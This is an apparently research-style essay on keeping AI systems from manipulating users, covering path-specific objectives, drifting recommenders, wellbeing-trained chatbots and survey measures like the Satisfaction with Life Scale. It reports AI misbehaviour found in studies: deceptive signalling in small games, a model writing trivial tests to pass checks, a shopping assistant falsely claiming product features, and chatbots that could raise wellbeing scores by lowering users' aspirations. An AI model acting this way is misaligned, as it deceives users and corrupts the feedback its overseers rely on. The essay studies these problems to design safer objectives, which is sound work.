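In the simplest notation, the path-specific objective for an action a is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

where ā is a default action, π is the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards, and Z_ā is the course that the delicate state would take after ā. The objective is the total reward if everything else responded to a while the delicate state developed as it would have after ā. In the causal diagram, this amounts to deleting the arrows that run into Z from the agent's action and from the later robust states. No path then leads from the decision through Z to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

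In the earlier example, an agitated user clicks on political posts 6 times, while a calm user clicks on them 4 times and on apolitical posts 5 times. Suppose the default is to show apolitical posts, which leave the user calm. The system then compares 4 clicks with 5 and shows apolitical posts. But if the default is to show political posts, the system assumes the user is agitated whichever posts it shows. If an agitated user would click on apolitical posts only 3 times, the system compares 6 clicks with 3 and shows political posts. The method therefore removes the incentive to agitate people, but a bad default can still lead the system to agitate them.

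Unlike a penalty, this objective makes the system indifferent to changes in the user. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They think having no incentive is often preferable, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. A system with this objective could show a gambler woodworking videos he would like, without being penalized if he came to love woodworking.

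It would gain nothing from his new interest either. A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a post by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, gives an example of the drawback. A site suggests five posts one after another, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Each cat post has a 50% chance of a click. The first panda post has only a 40% chance, but anyone who reads it gets hooked and clicks on all the others. Five cat posts get about 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts get 2. But the path-specific system calculates clicks as if the user's interest in pandas stayed the same, which gives only about 0.66 for five panda posts. It therefore shows cats, even though many users would have been happy to discover pandas.

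### Estimating the default course

To use the objective, designers have to estimate how the delicate state would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

| Method | What replaces the real delicate state | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Its course in a simulation where a trusted default policy acts instead of the agent | The designers can simulate the whole system well |
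| State baseline | Its course under a rule for how it usually changes | The designers know how it tends to develop |
| Fixed state | Its present value | They can record it and expect little change |

"The Influence Problem" treats the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as useful shortcuts. If the designers used the course the mental state actually takes under the agent's own policy, they would end up with the ordinary objective.

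The estimate mustn't depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the incentive returns. This is a practical problem for the recommender that Everitt and colleagues proposed, which uses the fixed-state method and is rewarded for the clicks that a frozen model of the user predicts. According to *Discovering Agents* (2022), designers commonly train such models on past clicks, so a change in how people react to the recommended content would also change the predicted clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post replied that this could work but would leave much less training data, and so might produce much worse recommendations.

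Designers also face a limit that more data can't overcome. Suppose Alice's assistant persuades her to join a gym. Her exercise tomorrow affects both her later health, which the objective counts, and her later standards, which the objective is supposed to hold at their default. To calculate the objective, we need to know how Alice would fare if her health responded to the exercise while her standards developed as if she hadn't exercised. We can't learn this from any experiment, because she can't both exercise and not exercise on the same day. In technical terms, the objective isn't *identifiable* from experiments when effects unfold over more than one step. Designers can still calculate it in a simulation, where they can run the same day twice and combine the results, but with real people they need further assumptions.

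The one-step case is easier but still needs an assumption that nobody can test. Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis*, developed an algorithm that tries out several actions and finds the best one with an intermediate variable held at its reference level. It ranks each action x by

$$\theta(x)=\sum_{z}P_x(Y=1\mid z)\,P_{x_0}(z)$$

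where z is the intermediate variable, Y = 1 is success and x₀ is the reference action. If success is a click, the formula takes the click rates that calm and agitated readers give a post and weights them by how common such readers are under the default.

This gives the right answer only if nothing unmeasured affects both a reader's mood and their clicks. A bad day at work, for example, might make someone more agitated and also more likely to click on anything. With this formula, the most manipulative posts are also the hardest to evaluate. If a post agitates 95 readers in 100, only the other 5 show how a calm reader responds to it, so the algorithm needs many more trials. Shrivastava and colleagues tested their method on a large set of advertising data, where the unwanted route might be an advert's position on the page, which is likely to be easier to measure than a reader's state of mind.

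### Barging someone into a river

Farquhar and colleagues first tested their objective in a tiny invented world where an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is too slow and earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but somebody is standing on it. The agent can push this person into a river and then take the short path.

| Agent | What it does | Reward | Reward with a penalty of 11 for barging |
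|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long way unless it has barged by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last column scores each agent by the standard the designers actually wanted. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and holds it at its present value. As long as the person is on the path, barging doesn't make the short way worth anything, so the agent takes the long way. It behaves as the designers wanted even though nobody specified a penalty for barging. In a world this simple, they could have written one. The method is meant for cases where they can't, though somebody still has to decide that the person's position is delicate.

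If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues say we often want this, since the agent adapts to changes it had no incentive to cause. Such adaptation can be more troubling when the change is in a person's mind, because it can lead to the same lock-in as the initial-reward objective. If a friend convinced Bob of conspiracy theories, a system that holds his present state fixed would keep showing them to him. This would keep him a believer, even though the system would gain nothing from his staying one.

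### A recommender whose users drift anyway

The other experiment used a simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who like what they see visit more often, and users become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them.

Each recommender is trained only to predict the next click. The incentive to change users comes from a second layer of training, called population-based training, in which many recommenders train in parallel and copies of the best ones replace the worst every few steps. A recommender whose users have become more predictable scores better and gets copied, even though it never planned to change them. Krueger and colleagues found that this second layer made users' interests change faster and further.

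They also isolated the effect in a simple game where one action loses half a point immediately and gains one point at the next step. A learner that optimizes only immediate reward should never choose that action. Learners almost never did under ordinary training, but they often did under population-based training with many learners. A company could therefore build a short-sighted recommender and then undo the short-sightedness through the way it selects which version to keep.

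Their own remedy was to move each recommender to a different group of users at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from its earlier influence. This worked in the simple games but not in the news simulation.

Farquhar and colleagues instead changed the score that decides which recommenders get copied. They treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the site as robust, because they thought a recommender may fairly win visitors by serving them well. With the fixed state, each recommender got the score it would have earned if users still had their original preferences. The policy baseline used the preferences users would have developed if shown random topics, and the state baseline assumed that users come to like their favourite topic slightly more at every step.

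Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts but didn't stop it. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others. The three versions didn't noticeably reduce accuracy or change how loyalty developed, and they added less than 15% to the training time.

The drift continued because the simulation isn't stable. Even random recommendations cause some drift, since people come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more, even without an incentive to change anyone, because it keeps showing people the same few topics. Moving the recommenders between users slowed the drift at first, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift then overtook that of the unmodified system.

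Krueger and colleagues built the instability into the simulation, so the result isn't evidence of how unstable real tastes are. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a more realistic case, in which the content that someone with a given worldview finds most interesting might also radicalise them. A path-specific recommender would show them that content because they find it interesting, and would radicalise them as a side effect. A penalty on the shift would at least count that change.

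### When one part of the mind stands in for another

An AI can also still influence a person through a part of the mind that the designers left unprotected. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) states that the lack of an incentive to control a variable matters in practice only if no other variable acts as its proxy. Armstrong and Gorman's post gives a detailed example.

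In a mobile game, an AI chooses an opponent for each new player and earns more when the player buys expensive items. A newcomer who loses to someone with a flashy weapon may conclude that the weapon decided the match, and buy it. To prevent this, the designers protect the newcomer's opinion of how good each item is, so the AI has to predict what the player would buy if that opinion hadn't changed.

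This works if the flashy weapon is a sword that is exactly as good as a cheap one. A player who still knew that the two were equal would buy the cheap sword, so the AI gains nothing by showing off the flashy one. But suppose the flashy weapon is a mace. A player who loses to a mace also starts to learn how to use one, and the designers haven't protected skills. The AI has to predict what someone would buy if they had learned to use the mace but kept their original opinion of it. The data contains no such person, because everyone who learned to use a mace also came to overrate it. Two models therefore fit the data equally well. If the AI's model attributes purchases to opinions, it predicts the cheap sword, and the protection works. If it attributes them to skills, it predicts the mace, and the AI keeps manipulating players as if there were no protection.

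*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a safeguard in which an AI makes predictions on the assumption that its output has no influence on reality. This safeguard has a similar problem, because any answer can appear valid if the assumption contradicts the AI's training data.

In a reply written on their behalf, the researchers behind the causal diagrams agreed that a variable isn't safe from influence just because the agent has no incentive to control it. They defended the concept of a control incentive because it identifies the variables an agent can use as subgoals. Armstrong thought the danger went beyond side effects, since the agent can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the protected variable.

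The designers could protect skills as well as opinions, and then whatever else turned out to be a proxy. But as another commenter pointed out, each new protection leaves the AI less able to increase purchases, and it would be easier to pick opponents at random. That might be acceptable for a game company, but a tutor would be useless if it no longer gained anything from its students' skills.

### A better job or lower standards

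The same trade-off appears when the objective is someone's satisfaction. To simplify, suppose that a person's reported satisfaction equals their circumstances minus their standards. The table shows how much each of an assistant's four options would change these numbers if the person's standards would otherwise stay the same.

| Action | Circumstances | Standards | Reported satisfaction | Path-specific score, with standards held at their default |
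|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the person a better job | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Talk them into expecting less | 0 | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Free them from a cruel standard | 0 | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Find them a job among much richer colleagues | +3 | +4 | −1 | +3 |

If only the first two actions are available, talking the person down scores higher than the better job under the ordinary objective, by 3 to 2. Under the path-specific objective, the better job scores higher, by 2 to 0. This is the result its designers hoped for, since the assistant gets credit for improving the person's life but not for persuading them to settle for less.

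But it also gets no credit for helping someone who thinks that anything short of perfection makes them worthless. Much of a good therapist's work is changing standards like that. In this model, freeing someone from a cruel standard is indistinguishable from talking them out of a reasonable one, so an objective that ignores one has to ignore both.

The job among richer colleagues has the opposite problem. It pays better, but the person would start comparing themselves with their colleagues and end up less satisfied than before. The path-specific objective ranks this job highest because it leaves out all effects on standards, including bad ones. Leaving them out is safe only if people's standards are stable enough that an unintended change is unlikely to hurt those people, which isn't the case in this example.

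### When the mind is all that counts

In the satisfaction example, the assistant can still do something useful because satisfaction depends partly on circumstances. Suppose instead that the reward depends only on the protected mental state, so that U = f(Z) for some function f. The path-specific objective replaces Z with its default course, which gives

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}=f(Z_{\bar a})\quad\text{for every action }a$$

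The action a doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so every action gets the same score, whether it cures depression or causes it, and training can't favor one action over another. If there is also a small penalty on actions, such as for computing time, the best policy is the one that minimizes the penalty, so a wellbeing chatbot trained this way would probably learn to say nothing.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) reports this indifference in a small game. One player sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal to another player, who bets on the number. The signaller earns something when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can earn more by causing a particular wrong bet. An ordinary agent learns to mislead the other player in those cases. The path-specific agent ignores its effect on the other player's decision. Because that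 effect is its only way to earn anything, all signals are equally good to it, and it doesn't even learn to report the number honestly.

In their other game, the method worked. A player who is usually strong but occasionally weak wants to avoid an attack. An ordinary agent learns to defend even when it's weak, so that it looks strong. The path-specific agent honestly retreats when it's weak, because retreating has some value to it whatever the opponent decides. Sahbane and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way won't try to influence people at all, even by persuading or teaching them.

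They got the best honest behaviour in both games with a *shield*, which checks each new policy for deception and keeps the old one if the check fails. The shield lets an agent influence people by telling the truth, but it needs a precise definition of deception and a safe policy to start from. Their version also checks every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

To use path-specific objectives for a tutor or a therapist, designers would have to divide the mind into a part to improve and a part to leave alone. They could give a tutor credit for what a student understands but not for how the student's political loyalties change. This division is reasonable for algebra, but in a course on the history of a civil war, understanding and loyalty are probably so closely connected that each could act as a proxy for the other, like the player's skills and opinions in the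 game.

The mathematics also allows effects to be separated more finely, by route instead of by part of the mind. An objective could count a change in belief that came from evidence and leave out a change in the same belief that came from flattery. But someone would have to represent the two routes separately and measure how much of the change came through each, which is hard when both operate at once, as when a charming teacher presents good evidence.

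Newer training methods leave out other kinds of effects, so they don't have to divide the mind. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) leave out later effects by training an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. They prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, so it gains nothing by making someone easier to please next month. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA wrote better programs, even though it earned less of the reward used in training.

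This method could credit the agent for relieving someone of a cruel standard, if the overseer expected a conversation to help. But the agent still gains by persuading the overseer that a conversation will help, and the method doesn't prevent single-step influence, such as flattery. If the overseer is also the user, the conversation changes the mind that judges it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) leaves out every effect that a system's output has on the world. It proposes an AI that only makes predictions and learns from a fixed set of data, so the effects of its predictions can never reward it. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a run on the bank, but training never favours the forecast for that reason. The paper proves that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions that include how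 rare dangerous predictors are to begin with.

The predictor has no goals for anyone's mind, so an assistant built on it would need a separate program to choose what to do. The predictor could forecast that a conversation would lower someone's standards by three points, but the designers of that program would still have to decide whether that counts as help.

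## A language model optimised for long-term wellbeing

One way to judge whether a conversation helped someone is by how their life goes afterwards. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode in which the model is trained for users' long-term wellbeing instead of their approval of its next reply. Wellbeing is then the state the model is trained to affect, so designers can't protect it from influence by leaving it out of the reward.

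Wellbeing in this proposal means how far an interaction supports someone's longer-term functioning and outcomes, even if it is unpleasant at the time. Examples include a woman in labour and an athlete straining for a personal record. Coding and summarising would keep ordinary preference training, and the new mode would cover relationships, habits and hard decisions.

### Three ways to score what happens later

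In one example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The answer "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be right on any one evening. Over several weeks, repeating it can keep the user from looking honestly at the situation, but ratings of single answers wouldn't reflect that effect.

Anderson and colleagues describe three training signals that might optimise a model for long-term wellbeing. The easiest is to score each reply for *behavioural markers* that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user live with uncertainty, inviting them to consider another person's view, and comforting them without endorsing their story. Researchers would first have to show that these markers predict better outcomes. A model could also learn the markers only as a style, for example by ending every reply with the same question about how the other person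 might feel. Training changes such habits easily. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that the chatbots trained on Love Reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model.

A more expensive signal comes from a *value model*, which reads part of a conversation and predicts how things will eventually turn out. The chatbot then gets feedback at every turn instead of waiting weeks for one result. To do this safely, Anderson and colleagues suggest potential-based shaping, a standard technique that adds the following bonus to each step:

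$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Here Φ is the predicted outcome, s_t is the conversation so far and γ is the discount on later steps. If a difficult question raises the prediction from 5 to 6, the chatbot immediately gets a bonus of about 1 point. When Φ is set to zero at the end, the discounted bonuses over a whole conversation add up to −Φ(s₀). The chatbot can't change that total, so shaping leaves the best policy the same and only helps the chatbot learn it faster. If the eventual outcome score rewards lowering people's standards, shaping will therefore help the chatbot learn to lower them. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that shaping doesn't help with specifying the objective.

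The signal that takes the most work to collect compares whole conversations and ranks them higher if they led to less regret or more clarity. It needs outcome labels gathered over time, and it resembles the final-reward objective, which gives the model an incentive to influence the person's final judgment.

They suggest measuring the outcomes themselves through opt-in follow-ups days or weeks later. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate the mode, then to train it once researchers had validated them. The evaluation could use two established questionnaires, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Researchers could add measures specific to a decision, such as later regret.

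The mode has several safeguards. Users choose whether the model acts as a *concierge*, which does what they ask, a *collaborator*, which thinks with them, or a *coach*, which challenges them. When the model pushes back, it gives a short reason based on the user's stated goals or the evidence. The user can overrule it, change the goal or leave the mode. The model should watch for patterns such as growing distress or dependence, and developers should repeat the same wellbeing tests after every major update.

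### Following advice without feeling better

The proposal rests partly on evidence that today's chatbots influence people without making them better off. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot had safety instructions, whether it gave concrete advice, and whether it had personal information about the user.

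| | Personal problems | Hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Said two to three weeks later that they had followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Wellbeing straight after the chat, compared with the hobby group | 0.09 lower | – |
| Wellbeing two to three weeks later, compared with the hobby group | 0.02 lower (no clear difference) | – |

The wellbeing score combined ten questionnaires about topics such as mood, sleep and anxiety. By the follow-up, it had returned roughly to its starting level in both groups. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was equally true when the advice was about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also improved later wellbeing by 0.05, but not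 above the hobby group's level.

The trial had no group that didn't chat, so it can't show that the advice did nothing. It also tested only a single conversation, and nobody had trained GPT-4o to improve wellbeing. It does show that a short chat can change what people say they do over the following weeks, with no lasting gain in wellbeing over small talk.

In one trial from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly its replies encouraged a relationship. In the first session, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the advantage had fallen to 4 points, yet people had become sadder about ending the conversations. The conversations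 had no discernible benefit for their emotional or social health. This supports the complaint that immediate ratings are a poor guide to long-term effects.

Products designed for mental health have done better. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, gave half of 1,964 distressed Mexican women access to an app based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Over six months, access improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, comparable to the effect of psychotherapy in other studies. The women also slept better and missed less work. Fewer than 10% were still using the app at six months, but the benefits lasted. When the researchers extended some women's access from three months to six, use rose by 39% without further improvement.

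Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, found smaller benefits from an app called Flourish among 486 American students over six weeks. Students with the app reported more positive feelings and less loneliness than a waiting-list group, but no less depression or anxiety. The evidence is weaker because three of the researchers work for the app's maker or hold shares in it, and comparison with a waiting list doesn't control for the attention the app group received.

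The exercises in these products come from psychological research, and the trials tested the finished products. Training a model on wellbeing scores would instead reinforce any behaviour that raises them. A questionnaire good enough to compare two apps can therefore still be unsafe as a reward, because training would use its scores to discover new ways of influencing people, which the apps' designers weren't doing with the trial scores.

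### Training on hindsight

Two training experiments come closer to the proposal. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers who had already learned how their purchases turned out. The researchers compared one of these assistants with one trained on immediate ratings, in a study with 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
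|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret, measured by whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants were about equally popular at first, but the one trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. This is good evidence for the proposal's central idea, that later feedback can correct a fault that immediate feedback rewards.

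It works for televisions because the chatbot can't talk a screen into having a higher resolution. In the researchers' model, the user's utility is

$$U(\tau;\theta)=\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t;\theta)$$

where τ is what happens after the conversation, a_t is what the user does, and θ stands for the user's preferences. The AI can distort the user's expectations, and hindsight removes that distortion. But θ is fixed throughout. In a conversation about how to live, the chatbot can change θ as well, so the person looking back may judge the outcome by standards that the chatbot gave them.

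*RLVER* (2025) rewards a model with a simulated user's emotion score at the end of a conversation, divided by the maximum score. The rewards are "verifiable" in the sense that a fixed procedure in the simulator produces them. If the simulated user ends at 90 out of 100, the model receives a reward of 0.9, whether it helped with the user's problem or made the problem seem unimportant.

### How Nadia's score could rise

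Suppose Nadia, a receptionist, has wanted for years to become a nurse. She switches on the coach mode because she feels stuck, and the company sends her a questionnaire three months later. A good coach might help her apply for a course, but by the time the questionnaire arrived she would probably be tired, short of money and unsure of herself. A chatbot could get a better score by persuading her that she never needed to be a nurse.

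The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, has five statements that people rate from 1 to 7. One is about how close their life is to their ideal, and Nadia's rating can rise if either her life or her ideal changes to bring the two closer. Another is about whether she has got the important things she wants, and she can agree with it more strongly after deciding that nursing wasn't important. The last is about whether she would change anything if she could live her life again, and a chatbot can affect her answer by how it talks about her past.

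There is evidence that conversation can change how people rate their life satisfaction. In *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, Schöne, Salecha and colleagues tested four chatbots on 2,922 people. One of the chatbots helped people retell their life as a hero's journey. All four improved a broad range of measures, including life satisfaction, compared with a control chatbot. The gains were short-term, so they probably came from changes in how people saw their lives rather than in their circumstances. Seeing one's life differently may be a real benefit, but it also means that a system rewarded for life satisfaction can receive a good deal of reward without changing anything outside the conversation.

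The PERMA Profiler is broader, with 23 questions answered on a scale from 0 to 10, so a single trick won't raise every score. But most of the answers still depend on the person's own judgment, which the chatbot may have changed. Several questions concern progress towards goals, and the easiest way to make progress is to set smaller goals. Words such as "often" can also be reinterpreted. If the chatbot praises Nadia for every completed errand, she may start counting errands as achievements and report that she achieves things often.

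A chatbot could also manipulate regret, which looks more robust because it concerns a particular decision. Nadia can only compare what happened with what she thinks would have happened otherwise, so the chatbot could lower her regret by exaggerating how badly nursing would have gone, or by reminding her of doubts she hardly had at the time. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002), photography students who had to choose one of their prints for good liked it more than students who could still swap. A system trained to minimise regret might therefore learn to nudge people towards decisions they can't reverse.

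The score can also rise without anyone's answer changing if fewer unhappy users reply. If 60 users would rate their lives an 8 and 40 would rate theirs a 3, the average is 6 when everyone replies, but 6.75 when half of the unhappy users don't. A chatbot that irritates people who aren't improving until they leave would therefore score higher than one that keeps trying to help them. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants, partly by paying them a higher rate for the follow-up. A company that relies on voluntary replies would probably hear back from a much smaller share. If it counted a missing reply as a bad outcome, the chatbot would score higher by pestering people to reply.

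This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, because training only has to favour versions whose users give higher scores. Several features of the proposal make it more likely that those higher scores come from influence. A follow-up after three months lets training reward slower kinds of influence. Real improvements are also small and hard to detect. If a better version of the mode raised scores by 0.05 standard deviations, a company would need about 6,300 users in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If lowering people's aspirations raised scores by more than that, training would pick it up sooner.

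### A different yardstick

Health researchers have studied for decades what happens when people's standards change between two questionnaires. They call this response shift, an idea that came from research on education and training. In 1979 George Howard and colleagues described a workshop meant to make people less dogmatic, after which the participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than before. In interviews, the participants said they hadn't realised at the start how dogmatic they were. The workshop had probably worked, even though their ratings didn't show it.

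Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (1999) divided response shift into three kinds. In *recalibration*, the numbers on the scale change meaning, as in the back-pain example. In *reprioritisation*, people change how much weight they give to different parts of life. In *reconceptualisation*, they change their idea of the thing they are rating. Nadia might call her job a 7 instead of a 5 after hearing about much worse ones, or decide that work matters less than her friends, or come to think of a good life as a calm one.

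One way to detect such a shift is the *then-test*, in which people re-rate their earlier life from their present perspective. Suppose Nadia first gave her life a 4 and now gives it a 6. If she now rates her old life a 6 too, the measured improvement disappears. But the then-test relies on memory. If the chatbot has persuaded her that she used to be miserable, she may rate her old life a 2, which doubles the measured improvement from two points to four. Another method has people rate short descriptions of fictional lives on the same scale. If Nadia gives the same fictional receptionist a 5 in March and a 7 in June, her use of the scale has probably changed. This method is harder to game because researchers can keep the descriptions out of training.

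Designers who detect a response shift still have to decide whether to subtract it from the score. A patient who learns to live well with an illness has often changed their priorities, and most of us would call that coping rather than an error. The app in Mexico taught women to reframe harmful thoughts, which is partly an attempt to change the standards they judged themselves by. If the designers subtracted every response shift, the app would get no credit for such changes, the same problem as in the satisfaction example.

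### Sour grapes and small mercies

Philosophers and economists have studied a related problem, *adaptive preferences*, which people form in response to what they can't have. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's preference changes through a process he isn't aware of and didn't choose. Elster contrasts this with *character planning*, in which people deliberately shape their own desires, as a Stoic might. Elster also distinguishes adaptive preferences, which tend to reverse when the options change, from preferences that come from learning. Someone who has tried both city and country life and prefers the country would still prefer it if a flat in the city became available.

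Nadia's case doesn't fit neatly into either of Elster's categories. Her desire changes because a system is rewarded more when it does, so the process isn't blind like the fox's, but she isn't planning it either. The result would be close to character planning with an assistant if she had asked the chatbot to help her let go of nursing, and closer to sour grapes if she had only asked to feel less stuck. Elster's test would be to offer her a place on a nursing course and see whether she turned it down.

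Amartya Sen used adaptation as an argument against measuring wellbeing by satisfaction at all. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discusses a survey of people near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, who were in a worse position. Sen argued that people deprived for a long time learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what seems impossible. He proposed judging wellbeing by what people are able to do and be.

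Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme taught them that they could expect better. A chatbot rewarded for life satisfaction would have had an incentive not to teach them this, because it gave them a reason to be dissatisfied. When hardship has already lowered people's standards, such a chatbot can benefit without lowering them itself.

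Critics object that this reasoning makes it too easy to dismiss what people say. Uma Narayan has argued that women who accept restrictive customs are often making a sensible bargain given bad options, and know what they are giving up. Elizabeth Barnes, in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), makes a similar objection about disabled people. If others can always dismiss their reports of good lives as mere adaptation, no testimony could count against the assumption that disability makes life worse. These are good reasons not to let a chatbot company discount the answers of users who seem too contented. But Barnes and Narayan are defending people's own judgments against outsiders, and their arguments are weaker when the judgment came from months of conversation with a system that benefited from it.

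### Better according to whom?

Whether a change in standards improves someone's life depends partly on what wellbeing is. *Hedonic* theories equate it with feeling good, *desire* theories with getting what one wants, and *objective-list* theories with having certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, whether or not one wants them. The table applies these theories to five things that might happen to Nadia.

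| What happens | Hedonic theory | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stops wanting to be a nurse and enjoys her days more | Better | Better by her new desires, but her old ambition is still unfulfilled | Little better, as she has achieved nothing more |
| She feels the same but gives higher numbers | No change | No change | No change |
| She wrongly remembers having had no real chance of becoming a nurse, and feels relieved | Better | Worse if she wants to know the truth about her life | Worse if knowledge is on the list |
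| She stops believing that one mistake makes her worthless | Better | Better if she wanted to be free of the belief | Probably better, as self-respect is a plausible item |
| She starts the course and is exhausted for a year | Worse for now | Better | Better |

All three theories treat the second row as a measurement error, which designers can work on without settling any philosophical question. The theories also agree, or nearly agree, about the fourth row. A better questionnaire would not remove their disagreement about the first and last rows. Desire theories also differ among themselves on whether Nadia's old or new desires count, which is the same problem as with Bob and Diana.

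In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from universities, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, draw on all three theories instead of choosing one. They want AI development to actively support human flourishing, as users define it for themselves, as well as prevent harm. They add a fourth theory, *perfectionism*, on which a good life consists in exercising human capacities well. They think a system should treat what the four theories value as interacting parts of a good life, because virtues help people reach worthwhile goals, which in turn bring satisfaction and happiness.

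Theories of wellbeing often agree in the end, and a chatbot that helped Nadia through nursing school might eventually do well by all of them. But if she answers a questionnaire at three months, the theories still disagree about how she is doing. Any training objective has to weigh her exhaustion against her progress, and if nobody chooses the weights, the questionnaire's scoring rule will set them. Anderson and colleagues say they needn't commit to a theory of wellbeing. That is fair when arguing that immediate approval is a bad target, but it is harder to maintain once a company has to write the reward.

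Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest measuring whether the AI helps someone complete a task while building the skills to do it later without help. This is less affected by changes in a person's standards. For example, talking Nadia out of nursing wouldn't improve her result on a practice exam. But the measure covers only part of a good life, and a chatbot could still raise its average score by steering people towards easier tasks.

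### Is a flawed measure better than engagement?

Anderson and colleagues anticipate the objection that long-term wellbeing is too noisy and private to measure. They agree that measuring it is difficult, but point out that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, and that this affects people's lives without anyone checking how. They ask for follow-ups that are voluntary, minimal and protective of privacy.

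The case for wellbeing over engagement as a training target is persuasive. In the Mexican trial, the women who improved most weren't the heaviest users, so a company that trained its model to increase use would have had the wrong target. But training on a wellbeing score makes one kind of harm harder to detect. When a company trains for engagement, someone hooked on its chatbot may still say in a survey that the habit is making them miserable, and the company can learn from that. If the company trains on the survey answers, manipulation scores best when it leaves people saying they are fine, so the survey is less likely to reveal the harm.

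This is a reason to keep some measures out of training permanently. Anderson and colleagues would move a follow-up measure from evaluation to training once it is validated, but validation shows only that a measure tracks wellbeing when nothing is optimising it. A company might train on the behavioural markers and reserve life satisfaction, the fictional lives and interviews by human researchers for checking the result. Even then, choosing between versions of the model by their results on the reserved measures is a mild form of training on them.

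### Consent from someone who is changing

The other objection is that a company should not decide what is good for people. Anderson and colleagues reply that users choose the mode, see its reasons and can leave. They concede that some paternalism remains, since defaults and labels also steer people, and they want those audited too. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish *consented guidance*, where users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals, from imposition, where somebody else sets the goals.

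These replies work well when the person's goal doesn't change. A smoker who asks a coach to argue with every excuse has agreed to be annoyed, and both can judge the coach by whether it helps the smoker quit. The smoker can also tell when the arguments have become unbearable and turn the mode off.

In Nadia's case, the chatbot could respect every safeguard and still talk her out of nursing to raise its score. She agreed to be challenged when she chose the coach role, and a good coach might also ask whether nursing is really her own dream or her mother's. The chatbot justifies the question by her stated goal, saying that the ambition is what makes her feel stuck. She could overrule it, and in the first week she does. By the third month she has changed her mind about nursing and no longer wants to. She consented before this change, but whether to override the chatbot is now up to her changed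 self, so neither the earlier nor the later Nadia can judge the whole change.

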